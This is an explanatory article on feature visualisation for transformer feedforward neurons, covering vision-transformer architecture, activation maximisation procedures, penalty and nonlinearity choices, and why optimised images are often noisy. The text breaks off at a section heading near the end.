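# Feature visualisation for transformer neurons: methods and validity

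## What it means to visualise a neuron in a transformer

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a neural network by finding the inputs that make some part of it respond most strongly. Usually, a researcher picks a part, runs an optimisation procedure to build an image that strongly activates it, and then looks at the image. The technique was developed on convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many vision models, have different components, which determine what a visualisation can sensibly target. The components of interest here are the neurons of the feedforward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

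### One photograph through a vision transformer

In 2020, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, until then used mostly for text, to images with as few changes as possible (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). Their model, the vision transformer (ViT), cuts an image into small squares and handles each square as if it were a word. ViT-B/16 is the "base" size of the model, with squares 16 pixels wide.

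Suppose the input is a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, 224 pixels on each side. The model cuts it into 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's embedding. The two counts match by coincidence; the "large" model turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because the vectors don't otherwise indicate where in the picture each patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front, bringing the total to 197. The class token doesn't correspond to any patch, and its final state is the input to the classifier.

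These vectors pass through 12 blocks. Writing $z$ for the vectors that enter a block, the block computes

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(z')),$$

where LN (layer normalisation) rescales each vector and FF is the feedforward layer. Attention is the only step at which patches exchange information. For each token it scores how well every other token matches, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors derived from all the tokens in those proportions; ViT-B/16 does this twelve times in parallel. After attention, the vector for a patch of gravel may carry something about the lizard.

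The feedforward layer takes each of the 197 vectors separately and applies the same weights to all of them:

$$h = \text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The first matrix maps 768 numbers to 3,072. GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The second matrix maps the 3,072 numbers back to 768. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, so each block has 3,072 neurons and the whole model has 36,864.

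The layer runs once per token, so a neuron has 197 values for each photograph. Leaving out the class token and laying the other 196 values on the 14 by 14 grid gives the neuron's activation map. The lizard example comes from *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022). For one neuron in the fifth block, the map of such a photograph is bright over the stones and dark over the animal. The architecture doesn't guarantee such a localised map, because attention can bring information from anywhere in the image to any patch, even in the first block. The network learned this locality and loses it in the last block, where the same paper shows a neuron for shopping carts whose map is fairly uniform across the picture.

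There is more reason to expect individual coordinates of $h$ to be meaningful than the 768 numbers that travel between blocks, because $h$ has what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. If you multiply a representation by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read it, the model behaves identically but its coordinates are all different. Where this change is possible, there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately prevents the change, which encourages features to align with coordinates but doesn't guarantee that they will.

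Other writers use "neuron" more loosely. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualise the 768 hidden dimensions of ViT-B/16, which they treat as channels. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity measures in neuroscience, assumes that a vision transformer has no canonical neuron axis and counts every pairing of a token with a hidden dimension as a candidate neuron, which gives 197 × 768 candidates. Results about "ViT neurons" from papers like these do not necessarily apply to the feedforward layer.

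### What changes in a language model

A language model has the same kind of blocks but takes text, which it first splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, then passes the vectors through attention and feedforward layers. As in the vision model, the feedforward layer handles each position independently, so a neuron has one value at each position in the text rather than one at each image patch.

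A pixel's colour can be changed slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token, because the vocabulary has nothing in between. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) attributes the long failure to extend feature visualisation to text to this discreteness. It reports that earlier attempts to optimise a continuous substitute for the tokens had not worked on BERT, a well-known language model from 2018, and had only moderate success on smaller models. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for activating text, gives the same reason.

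The neurons have changed as well. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up feedforward layers, notes that gated layers have largely replaced the simple kind in modern language models, among them Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A gated neuron takes two readings of its input vector and multiplies them:

$$h_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

with Swish a smooth function much like GELU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the second reading, and that it then adds its output vector to the running representation or subtracts it. An input that maximises the neuron therefore covers half of what it does. The other half needs a search for the minimum.

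### Constructing an input or finding one

Let $f(x)$ be the activation to study, as a function of the input $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

A neuron in a vision transformer has 196 or 197 values, and Ghiasi and colleagues define $f$ as their sum over the patches. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes, usually by repeated small steps along the gradient of $f$.

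*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name and the definition, with the added condition that $x$ have a fixed length, $\lVert x\rVert = \rho$. Without some such condition, a unit that just computes $w \cdot x$ has no maximum, because its activation grows without limit as the image gets more intense. With the length fixed, the maximum is at $x^* = \rho\, w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is a picture of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and gradient steps may stop at a local peak. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images per unit and were surprised to find that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. However, they used small, pre-transformer networks and images of handwritten digits and 12-pixel squares of natural scenes, so their result is weak evidence that the same would happen in a ViT.

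The alternative is to search a dataset $D$ for the real inputs with the highest activation, which maximises the same $f$ over $D$ alone. Geva and colleagues did this for ten sampled neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model. They retrieved the 25 training-text fragments that activated each neuron most and had graduate students look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the fragments often just ended in the same word, while in the higher layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

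That is a fairly good result for a method that requires no optimisation, so constructing inputs needs some justification. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gives the usual one, which is that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from things that merely accompany the causes. Suppose that the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show lizards on gravel, because that is where people photograph lizards. We cannot tell from the photographs alone whether the neuron responds to the lizard or the gravel. An optimiser that starts from random noise adds a lizard only if a lizard raises the activation. For the neuron in the fifth block, Ghiasi and colleagues guessed "gravel" from the synthetic image, and the activation map of the real photograph supported their guess.

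Sometimes a network fails to separate two things that occur together. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) constructed images for the "dumbbell" output of an image classifier, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The top-scoring photographs would also have been full of arms, but nobody could have told from them whether the arms affected the score.

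One weakness of optimisation is that it adds whatever raises the activation, including patterns that no camera would ever record. Real images belong to the world the network was trained for. A dataset also includes images that activate the neuron weakly or moderately, whereas optimisation by default produces only one extreme. The choice of method can also depend on compute. Thompson and colleagues observe that one pass over a dataset serves thousands of neurons at once, while constructing inputs requires the same computation again for each neuron, so it uses less compute only when a few neurons are of interest.

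### From DeepDream to transformers

For some years after 2009, the method's best-known products were closer to art than to measurement. *Inceptionism* also described a variant that amplifies whatever a whole layer already detects in a photograph, so that clouds come to look like birds. Two weeks later, the three researchers released the code in *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its lasting name. Olah and Mordvintsev returned to the scientific question with Ludwig Schubert in *Feature Visualization*, which gave pictures for the channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this as a move from showing what the network as a whole responds to, to showing what individual neurons do.

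As late as 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that nobody had directly visualised the features of vision transformers, although they had already produced images for whole classes themselves. They applied their method to 38 models. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues visualised neurons in Pythia-12B, a language model. By 2026, researchers were often visualising something other than neurons, for reasons related to what neurons represent.

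### Neurons, features and directions

Visualising a neuron makes most sense if the neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons stand for several and are called polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

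The leading explanation is superposition. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses, can be a direction, or particular mixture of many neurons, rather than a single neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network that tolerates some overlap can fit in far more. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was rarely present, the networks arranged the five as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along its neighbour, which a nonlinearity with a suitable threshold can remove. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is harder to remove. The benefit of storing more features outweighs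 this interference as long as neighbouring features are rarely active together.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The network must predict the next token from four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap in the example.

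A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering the directions. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i g_i(a)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned set and the strengths $g_i(a)$, called latents, are zero for most inputs. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes it to use few at a time. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a set of 4,096 directions for a layer with 512 neurons. A latent is a function of the input like any other, so it can take the place of $f$ in activation maximisation, and *ContextBench* recommends latents as more precise targets than neurons. How much more is open to dispute, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) indicates.

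### Intelligible and faithful

Whatever the target, a visualisation can fail in two unrelated ways. It is unintelligible if people cannot recognise or agree on what it shows, and unfaithful if it misrepresents what the unit does in the network.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made a similar distinction for explanations of language-processing systems between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and it is always possible to find an input on which it is wrong.

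A clear but unfaithful feature visualisation is more dangerous than a noisy one, which at least gives the viewer a reason to doubt it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a convolutional classifier so that an output unit that responds to feathers in ordinary photographs yields a donut when visualised. This took deliberate tampering, but it shows that how good a picture looks is no evidence that it is faithful.

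Some recent work uses "faithful" in a weaker sense. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the failures of existing methods into the perceptually uninterpretable and the mechanistically unfaithful, much the same split as above. In its formal treatment, however, a set of images counts as faithful if it activates the unit strongly enough. An image of meaningless noise can easily pass that test without showing how the neuron responds to a photograph of a lizard.

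## Running activation maximisation on a vision transformer

Ghiasi and colleagues make one picture per neuron. For a neuron in ViT-B/16, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the 12 blocks and one of its 3,072 neurons.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Make eight copies of the image, randomly shift and recolour each one and add noise to it, then run the copies through the network as far as the chosen block.
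4. In each copy, read the neuron's value after the GELU at every patch. Add up the values over patches and copies, and subtract a penalty for roughness.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the pixels of the original image, and move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 400 steps, with fresh random changes to the copies each time.

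They then set the finished picture beside the photographs that activate the same neuron most, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

### A neuron with four pixels

A toy example makes step 5 concrete. Suppose a neuron sees four pixels in a row, has no nonlinearity, and has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so that

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4.$$

The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) at every $x$. Gradient ascent repeatedly adds $\eta \nabla f(x)$ to $x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from zero with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and an activation of 0.4. After ten steps the pixels are (1, −1, 1, −1) and the activation is 4. The pixels now match the weights and look like light and dark stripes. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so it must be recomputed at every step, and the final image is not a copy of any set of weights.

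If we start from noise instead, say (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4), the activation begins at −0.4, and ten steps raise it to 3.6 at (1.3, −0.8, 0.9, −0.6). The stripes appear, but they are uneven, entirely because of the starting point. The gradient never removes this unevenness because it doesn't affect the activation. More steps would make the stripes stronger and the leftover noise relatively fainter, but would not erase it. Some details of a finished picture may therefore have nothing to do with the neuron, so it is worth running the procedure from several starting points and looking for what the results share.

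### Before or after the nonlinearity

Step 4 involves a choice that is easy to overlook. Write $t$ for the neuron's pre-activation, which is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The GELU turns it into

$$\text{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced the function as an alternative to ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero. The GELU weights inputs by their magnitude instead of gating them by their sign, so slightly negative inputs still have some effect.

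Ghiasi and colleagues maximise a neuron's value after the GELU. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), which traces the neurons behind a classifier's predictions, also defines a neuron as the first linear layer's output after the activation function. Earlier, Erhan and colleagues used the value before the nonlinearity.

With a single patch, maximising before or after the GELU hardly affects the result, because the image with the largest positive $t$ also has the largest GELU($t$). With a sum over patches, the choice can change which image scores highest. Suppose two images have two patches each. The first has pre-activations of 3 and −3, which sum to 0 before the GELU and about 2.99 after it. The second has pre-activations of 1 and 1, which sum to 2 before the GELU and about 1.68 after it. The second image therefore scores higher before the GELU, but the first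 scores higher after it. The rest of the network receives the values after the GELU, where a patch that strongly suppresses the neuron counts for almost nothing. That seems right for a neuron that responds to gravel, since a lizard in the middle of the picture shouldn't count against the gravel around it.

The drawback of maximising the value after the GELU is a weak gradient where the neuron is off. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the GELU is negative for every negative pre-activation $t$ and approaches zero from below as $t$ falls, so it must have a minimum in between. The minimum is about −0.17, at $t \approx -0.75$, and the curve rises again as $t$ decreases further. At a patch with $t = -1$ the slope is −0.08, so ascent pushes the pre-activation slightly further down. At a patch with $t = 2$ the slope is 1.09. Patches where the neuron is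 already on therefore dominate the gradient, and if the neuron is off everywhere in the starting noise, the optimiser has only a weak gradient to follow.

### The negative direction

*Feature Visualization* mentions that optimisation can also produce a very negative example. For a gated neuron in a language model, that means minimising the output. This is nearly useless for a GELU neuron, because its output at any patch can't fall below −0.17, and a mildly negative pre-activation $t$ is enough to reach that value. An image that drives $t$ to −10 gives an output of almost exactly zero, about the same as an image that gives $t = 0$. Finding the inputs that oppose the neuron most strongly therefore requires minimising $t$ itself.

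Visualising what makes a neuron's pre-activation negative is worthwhile only if the network uses negative pre-activations. Language models apparently do. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that clamping only the negative pre-activations of a small, selected group of neurons damaged the models' grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons. Vision transformers may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that they leave negative pre-activations unused.

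### One patch or all of them

A neuron has a value at every patch, much as a convolutional filter has one at every position. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes between maximising a filter's response at one position and maximising it over the whole channel, and uses the whole channel for most of its pictures. For a transformer neuron, the equivalent of the whole-channel objective is the sum of its values over all patches.

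When the objective is the neuron's activation summed over all 196 patches, the optimiser can increase it by repeating the same feature in every patch. A neuron that responds to gravel in a single patch can therefore produce an image covered in gravel, so such an image is poor evidence that the neuron needs a large area of it.

The alternative is to maximise the neuron at a single patch. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, a web article on visualising image models, applies both methods to ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, and to the larger ViT-L/16. The units it visualises are coordinates of the feedforward layer's output, after the second matrix, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. With a single-patch target, the picture generally concentrated on that patch's own square, although attention could have drawn on the whole image. This fits the localised activation maps that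 Ghiasi and colleagues found. This concentration also limits what the picture can show, since one patch of ViT-B/16 covers 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which leaves little room for a recognisable object.

### The penalty and its sign

Unconstrained ascent tends to fill the image with fine noise, so the procedure penalises total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. Write $S$ for the chosen neuron's activation summed over patches, $c_k(x)$ for the $k$-th altered copy of the image $x$, $TV$ for total variation and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty. The optimiser should then look for the image that maximises

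$$J(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big( S(c_k(x)) - \lambda\, TV(c_k(x)) \Big).$$

Ghiasi and colleagues put a plus sign in front of $\lambda$, although they too write the problem as a maximisation. Read literally, their formula rewards rough images, which contradicts the paper's text. The plus sign probably comes from thinking of the problem as a minimisation, since minimising $-S + \lambda TV$ is the same as maximising $S - \lambda TV$. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of the method, constructs images for class outputs by minimising a loss, so a plus sign on the penalty is correct there. Zhu and Cangelosi use a minus sign when they combine maximisation with the same penalty.

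*Plug-In Inversion* defines total variation as

$$TV(x) = \sum_{\Delta_i, \Delta_j \in \{0,1\}} \Big( \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+\Delta_i,\, j+\Delta_j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

The outer sum compares every pixel with its neighbour below, its neighbour to the right and its neighbour on the diagonal. (The fourth term compares each pixel with itself and is zero.)

The toy neuron shows how the penalty can mislead. Suppose its four pixels are limited to values between −1 and 1, and total variation is simplified to the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) have an activation of 4 and a total variation of 6, so they score $4 - 6\lambda$. A picture with a single edge, (1, −1, −1, −1), scores $2 - 2\lambda$, and a uniform picture scores 0. The stripes score highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the single edge when it is between 0.5 and 1, and the uniform picture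 when it is above 1. Fine stripes always activate the neuron most, but a strong penalty prevents the optimisation from selecting them. *Feature Visualization* makes the same point about real images, where the penalty discourages genuine edges along with noise.

On real networks, the choice of the penalty's weight can matter a lot. *Plug-In Inversion* shows images of the "ATM" class generated from a ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, that was trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Small weights gave noisy images and large weights gave blurry ones. Once the method also shifted the image's colours at random, the weight made little difference, and the penalty could be dropped.

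The weight that Ghiasi and colleagues chose for neurons, 0.00005, looks very light. They don't give a formula for total variation in their neuron paper. If they used the one above, a 224-pixel image of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total variation of about 1,640, and the penalty is 0.08. Adding that noise improves the objective if it raises the neuron's total activation over 196 patches by more than 0.08, which is a small increase. Most of the protection against noise in this recipe probably comes from the random changes to the copies.

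### Settings and cost

The optimiser is Adam, which divides each pixel's step by a running estimate of the size of that pixel's gradient. Each pixel therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small the neuron's gradients are, which may be why the same settings worked for many different networks. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0 along half a cosine wave. It is about 0.085 after 100 of the 400 steps, 0.05 after 200 and 0.015 after 300, so the early steps can rearrange the whole image and the late steps make only small changes.

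The batch of 8 consists of the eight altered copies of one image, and their gradients all flow back to the same pixels. Each image therefore takes 400 × 8 = 3,200 forward and backward passes. *Plug-In Inversion* can take far more, up to 89,600 passes, because it builds each class image in seven stages of 400 steps with up to 32 copies at each step.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that a visualisation takes at most 90 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. For one neuron this is trivial. For all 36,864 neurons of ViT-B/16 it adds up to

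$$36{,}864 \times 90 \text{ s} = 3{,}317{,}760 \text{ s} \approx 38.4 \text{ GPU-days}.$$

This is an upper bound for one picture per neuron. Nine starting points per neuron, as Erhan and colleagues used, would raise it to almost a year on the same card. By comparison, Ghiasi and colleagues ran a pass over ImageNet's training photographs in less than an hour on one card, and a single pass can cover every neuron. Constructing images is easy to spread over many cards, however, because no neuron's picture depends on another's.

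### What came out

Ghiasi and colleagues worked with 38 pretrained models. Only two were ViTs from the original family, and the rest were variants: six DeiTs (which need less training data), five CoaTs, three ConViTs, six PiTs, ten Swins and six Twins. Some of these variants build in assumptions borrowed from convolutional networks or restrict which patches can attend to each other. The paper's appendix has sample pictures for about thirty of the models.

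Activation maximisation on neurons in the feedforward layers produced images that the researchers could interpret. In ViT-B/32, the images showed edges and textures for early blocks, parts of objects for middle blocks, and whole objects for late blocks. *Feature Visualization* had reported much the same order in GoogLeNet, so the progression doesn't seem to depend on convolution.

The same procedure failed on the attention layer's *queries* and *keys*, which the layer compares to set its weights, and on its *values*, which it adds up using those weights. In ViT-B/16, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. When Ghiasi and colleagues maximised individual coordinates, high-frequency patterns dominated the images, and those from early blocks looked no different from those from deep blocks. Coordinates of the vectors that enter the attention layers gave slightly better results, with roughly meaningful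 images in early blocks but none in deep ones. The paper attributes the failures to too many features sharing too few dimensions.

All of these are judgements by eye. The paper calls the feedforward pictures "significantly more interpretable", but not on the basis of a statistical test. It reports no ratings by independent viewers and no count of how many neurons gave a readable picture, and it doesn't explain how it selected the pictures it prints. The contrast between feedforward neurons and keys is probably real, since the paper applied the same method to both and the printed failures are easy to see. But its evidence shows only that feedforward neurons can give readable pictures, not that most of them do. This matters because the paper later uses the pictures to support claims about image backgrounds, spatial information and abstract concepts.

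Pictures made for class outputs are easier to check, because each class has a label. *Plug-In Inversion* made one picture per class from ViT-B/32 and tested the pictures on a range of other classifiers. On average, the classifiers assigned 77% of the pictures to the intended class, compared with 35% for pictures made by the older DeepDream method. There is no equivalent test for a neuron in the fifth block, because nobody knows in advance what it detects.

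In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) provide some numerical evidence on the choice of target for another kind of unit, the coordinates of the image encoder's output. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the six coordinates that contributed most to the predicted class, built an image that maximised their sum, and checked whether the same classifier gave that image the same class.

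| Model | Raw coordinates | Sparse autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (trained without labels) | 8% | 89% |

Raw coordinates worked fine for the convolutional network, where latents did slightly worse, but they were nearly useless for the two transformers. This agrees with what Ghiasi and colleagues saw in the attention layers. It also suggests that a failed visualisation of a transformer may be due to the target and not the optimiser, because Yamauchi and colleagues used the same image-building method for both raw coordinates and latents. They didn't test feedforward neurons, however, so the results don't cover those. The test also didn't involve human viewers, and a classifier may recognise a class in an image that looks like noise to a person.

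### A different recipe on the same network

Zhu and Cangelosi later proposed a single framework for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and ran it on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional classifiers. Their images of the transformer's inner layers were less readable than those of the convolutional networks. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the two methods share little beyond gradient ascent.

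| | Ghiasi and colleagues | Zhu and Cangelosi |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | neuron after the GELU (3,072 per block) | hidden dimension (768 per block) |
| Blocks shown for ViT-B/16 | all 12 | 1 to 5 |
| What the optimiser changes | pixels | Fourier coefficients |
| Measures against noise | total variation penalty, jitter, colour shifts, added noise | random transformations such as jitter, scaling and rotation |
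| Steps | 400 | 1,000 |

The choice of unit is the most likely reason for the disagreement, since Ghiasi and colleagues also got poor results from vectors of 768 numbers. The hidden dimensions are coordinates of the running vector to which each block adds its output, so a strong value in one coordinate can persist from block to block. Ghiasi and colleagues warn that this can make pictures of the same coordinate in successive layers look alike, so a picture labelled "block 5" may partly show what block 2 added.

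Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels probably helps less than Zhu and Cangelosi suggest. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine grain, and they write that optimising the waves' coefficients inherently suppresses fine noise. The transform can't do this alone, because plain gradient ascent on the coefficients moves the image in the same direction as plain ascent on the pixels. *Feature Visualization* also recommends rescaling the frequencies to have equal energy, which does change the direction of steepest ascent, but the algorithm Zhu and Cangelosi print doesn't include this step. If their code matches the printed algorithm, any improvement must come from the random transformations.

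For class outputs, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw score instead of the probability computed from it, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, with two classes, if the target class has a score of 2 and its rival has 0, the target's probability is 0.88. Lowering the rival's score to −2 raises that probability to 0.98 without adding anything that belongs to the target class. Using raw scores, all four networks produced red and black spots for the ladybug class, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models give more abstract pictures. However, the transformer was both the largest of the four, with 86 million parameters against at most 25.6 million for the others, and the only one that wasn't convolutional, so their comparison can't separate the effect of size from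 that of architecture.

They also applied the method to photographs. Starting from a picture of a ladybug, they raised the score for "monarch butterfly" over 30 steps while keeping every pixel close to its original value (within 0.05 for the transformer, on a scale from 0 to 1). The classifier then labelled the photograph "monarch butterfly", though a human viewer would still see a ladybug. When magnified ten times, the changes to the transformer's input formed a grid, which Zhu and Cangelosi tentatively attributed to the way the network splits images into patches.

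## Why the optimised images are often unintelligible

Without a penalty or random changes to the image, activation maximisation usually produces noise. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a convolutional classifier. The optimised image strongly activates the output, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, meaningless texture.

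The images may be unintelligible because of the network's sensitivity to fine detail, the decision to look for a maximum, the choice of unit, or the design of the transformer. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Fine patterns are cheap

Any image is a sum of coarse patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and fine patterns that alternate every few pixels. Suppose an image contains just one of each, with strengths $c$ (coarse) and $d$ (fine), and a unit's activation is

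$$f = c + 2d.$$

Suppose also that $c$ varies by about 10 in natural images and $d$ by about 0.5. The coarse pattern then changes the activation by about 10 and the fine pattern by about 1. Anyone who tested the unit on photographs would conclude that it responds to the coarse pattern.

Gradient ascent suggests the opposite, because the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere and each step therefore adds twice as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one. Starting from a blank image, the activation reaches 10 when $c = 2$ and $d = 4$. The coarse pattern is then at a fifth of its usual strength and the fine pattern at eight times its own. The fine pattern has 80% of the image's energy (squared strength), compared with about 0.25% in natural images. The optimiser adds whatever raises the activation most for a given change in the pixels, regardless of how much each pattern varies in natural images.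 The resulting image accurately reflects the unit's weights, but it is a misleading guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found this imbalance in a vision transformer. They made ten images for each of its 1,000 output units and computed the average spectrum, which shows how much of each frequency the images contain. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet's training photographs, even though the method used to make them, taken from *Feature Visualization*, deliberately amplifies low frequencies.

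The effect did not appear in LeNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks. Fel and colleagues suggest that the amplification stops working in very deep networks, but a ViT differs from VGG in much more than depth, so the comparison can't confirm this. They also measured only output units, and the spectra of pictures for feedforward neurons could be different.

Sensitivity to fine patterns also helps to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of a small, often invisible change. Gradient ascent can produce such a change if it starts from a photograph instead of noise, as with the ladybug that a classifier came to label "monarch butterfly". The change can be invisible because it consists of many small parts. If the example had 100 different fine patterns instead of one, each with a weight of 0.2 and the same natural variation of 0.5, they would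 vary independently in a photograph and mostly cancel out, so their total effect on the activation would still be only about 1. An optimiser could push all 100 in the direction that raises the activation. Changing each by 0.5, no more than its usual variation, would add 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10, as much as the coarse pattern usually does.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, reduces this sensitivity. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the frequencies in the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to its input, averaged over 1,000 images. Ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, while adversarially trained ones were sensitive mainly to low frequencies. According to Fel and colleagues, high-frequency patterns are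 also less common in visualisations of adversarially trained networks. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because training that reduces the sensitivity also reduces these patterns. Adversarial training is less useful for understanding the original network, because it produces a different one.

This explanation may still apply to vision transformers, even though they depend less on fine detail in photographs. When Ghiasi and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of ImageNet photographs, ResNets lost a lot of accuracy but ViTs lost little. Filtering shows how much fine detail matters at its natural strength, but an optimiser is not limited to that strength. In the example above, removing the fine pattern from a photograph changes the unit's response very little, although the fine pattern has twice the weight of the coarse one.

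A more serious complication is that fine patterns do not clearly need smaller pixel changes than coarse ones to affect a ViT. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) computed small adversarial changes for several networks. The changes were concentrated at low frequencies for ResNet-50 but covered almost the whole spectrum for the ViT. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a wide range of sensitivity in convolutional networks too, so the contrast may depend on how one measures it.

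An optimiser with no preference for any frequency would still produce a picture that looks like noise, because most of an image's Fourier coefficients are at high frequencies. Only π/36, or about 9%, of the coefficients have frequencies below one third of the highest frequency along an axis. A change with equal energy in every coefficient therefore has 91% of its energy above that threshold, whereas photographs have little energy at high frequencies.

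Some of the fine detail may not reflect anything the network has learned. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, which are filters that skip positions as they move across the image. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back to only one position per window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the high-frequency content of a ResNet-50's gradients jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, but a version with average pooling behaved quite differently. When they removed the high frequencies from the gradients of trained networks, the filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as the originals. They report similar filtering results for a ViT, although a standard ViT has no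 max-pooling.

But noisy gradients don't always lead to noisy pictures. Muzellec and colleagues saw the same effect of max-pooling in VGG16, yet Fel and colleagues found no excess of high frequencies in pictures from VGG. The texture in the bell pepper image also can't be merely a by-product of how gradients pass through the network, because it strongly activates the bell pepper output.

### A maximum is untypical

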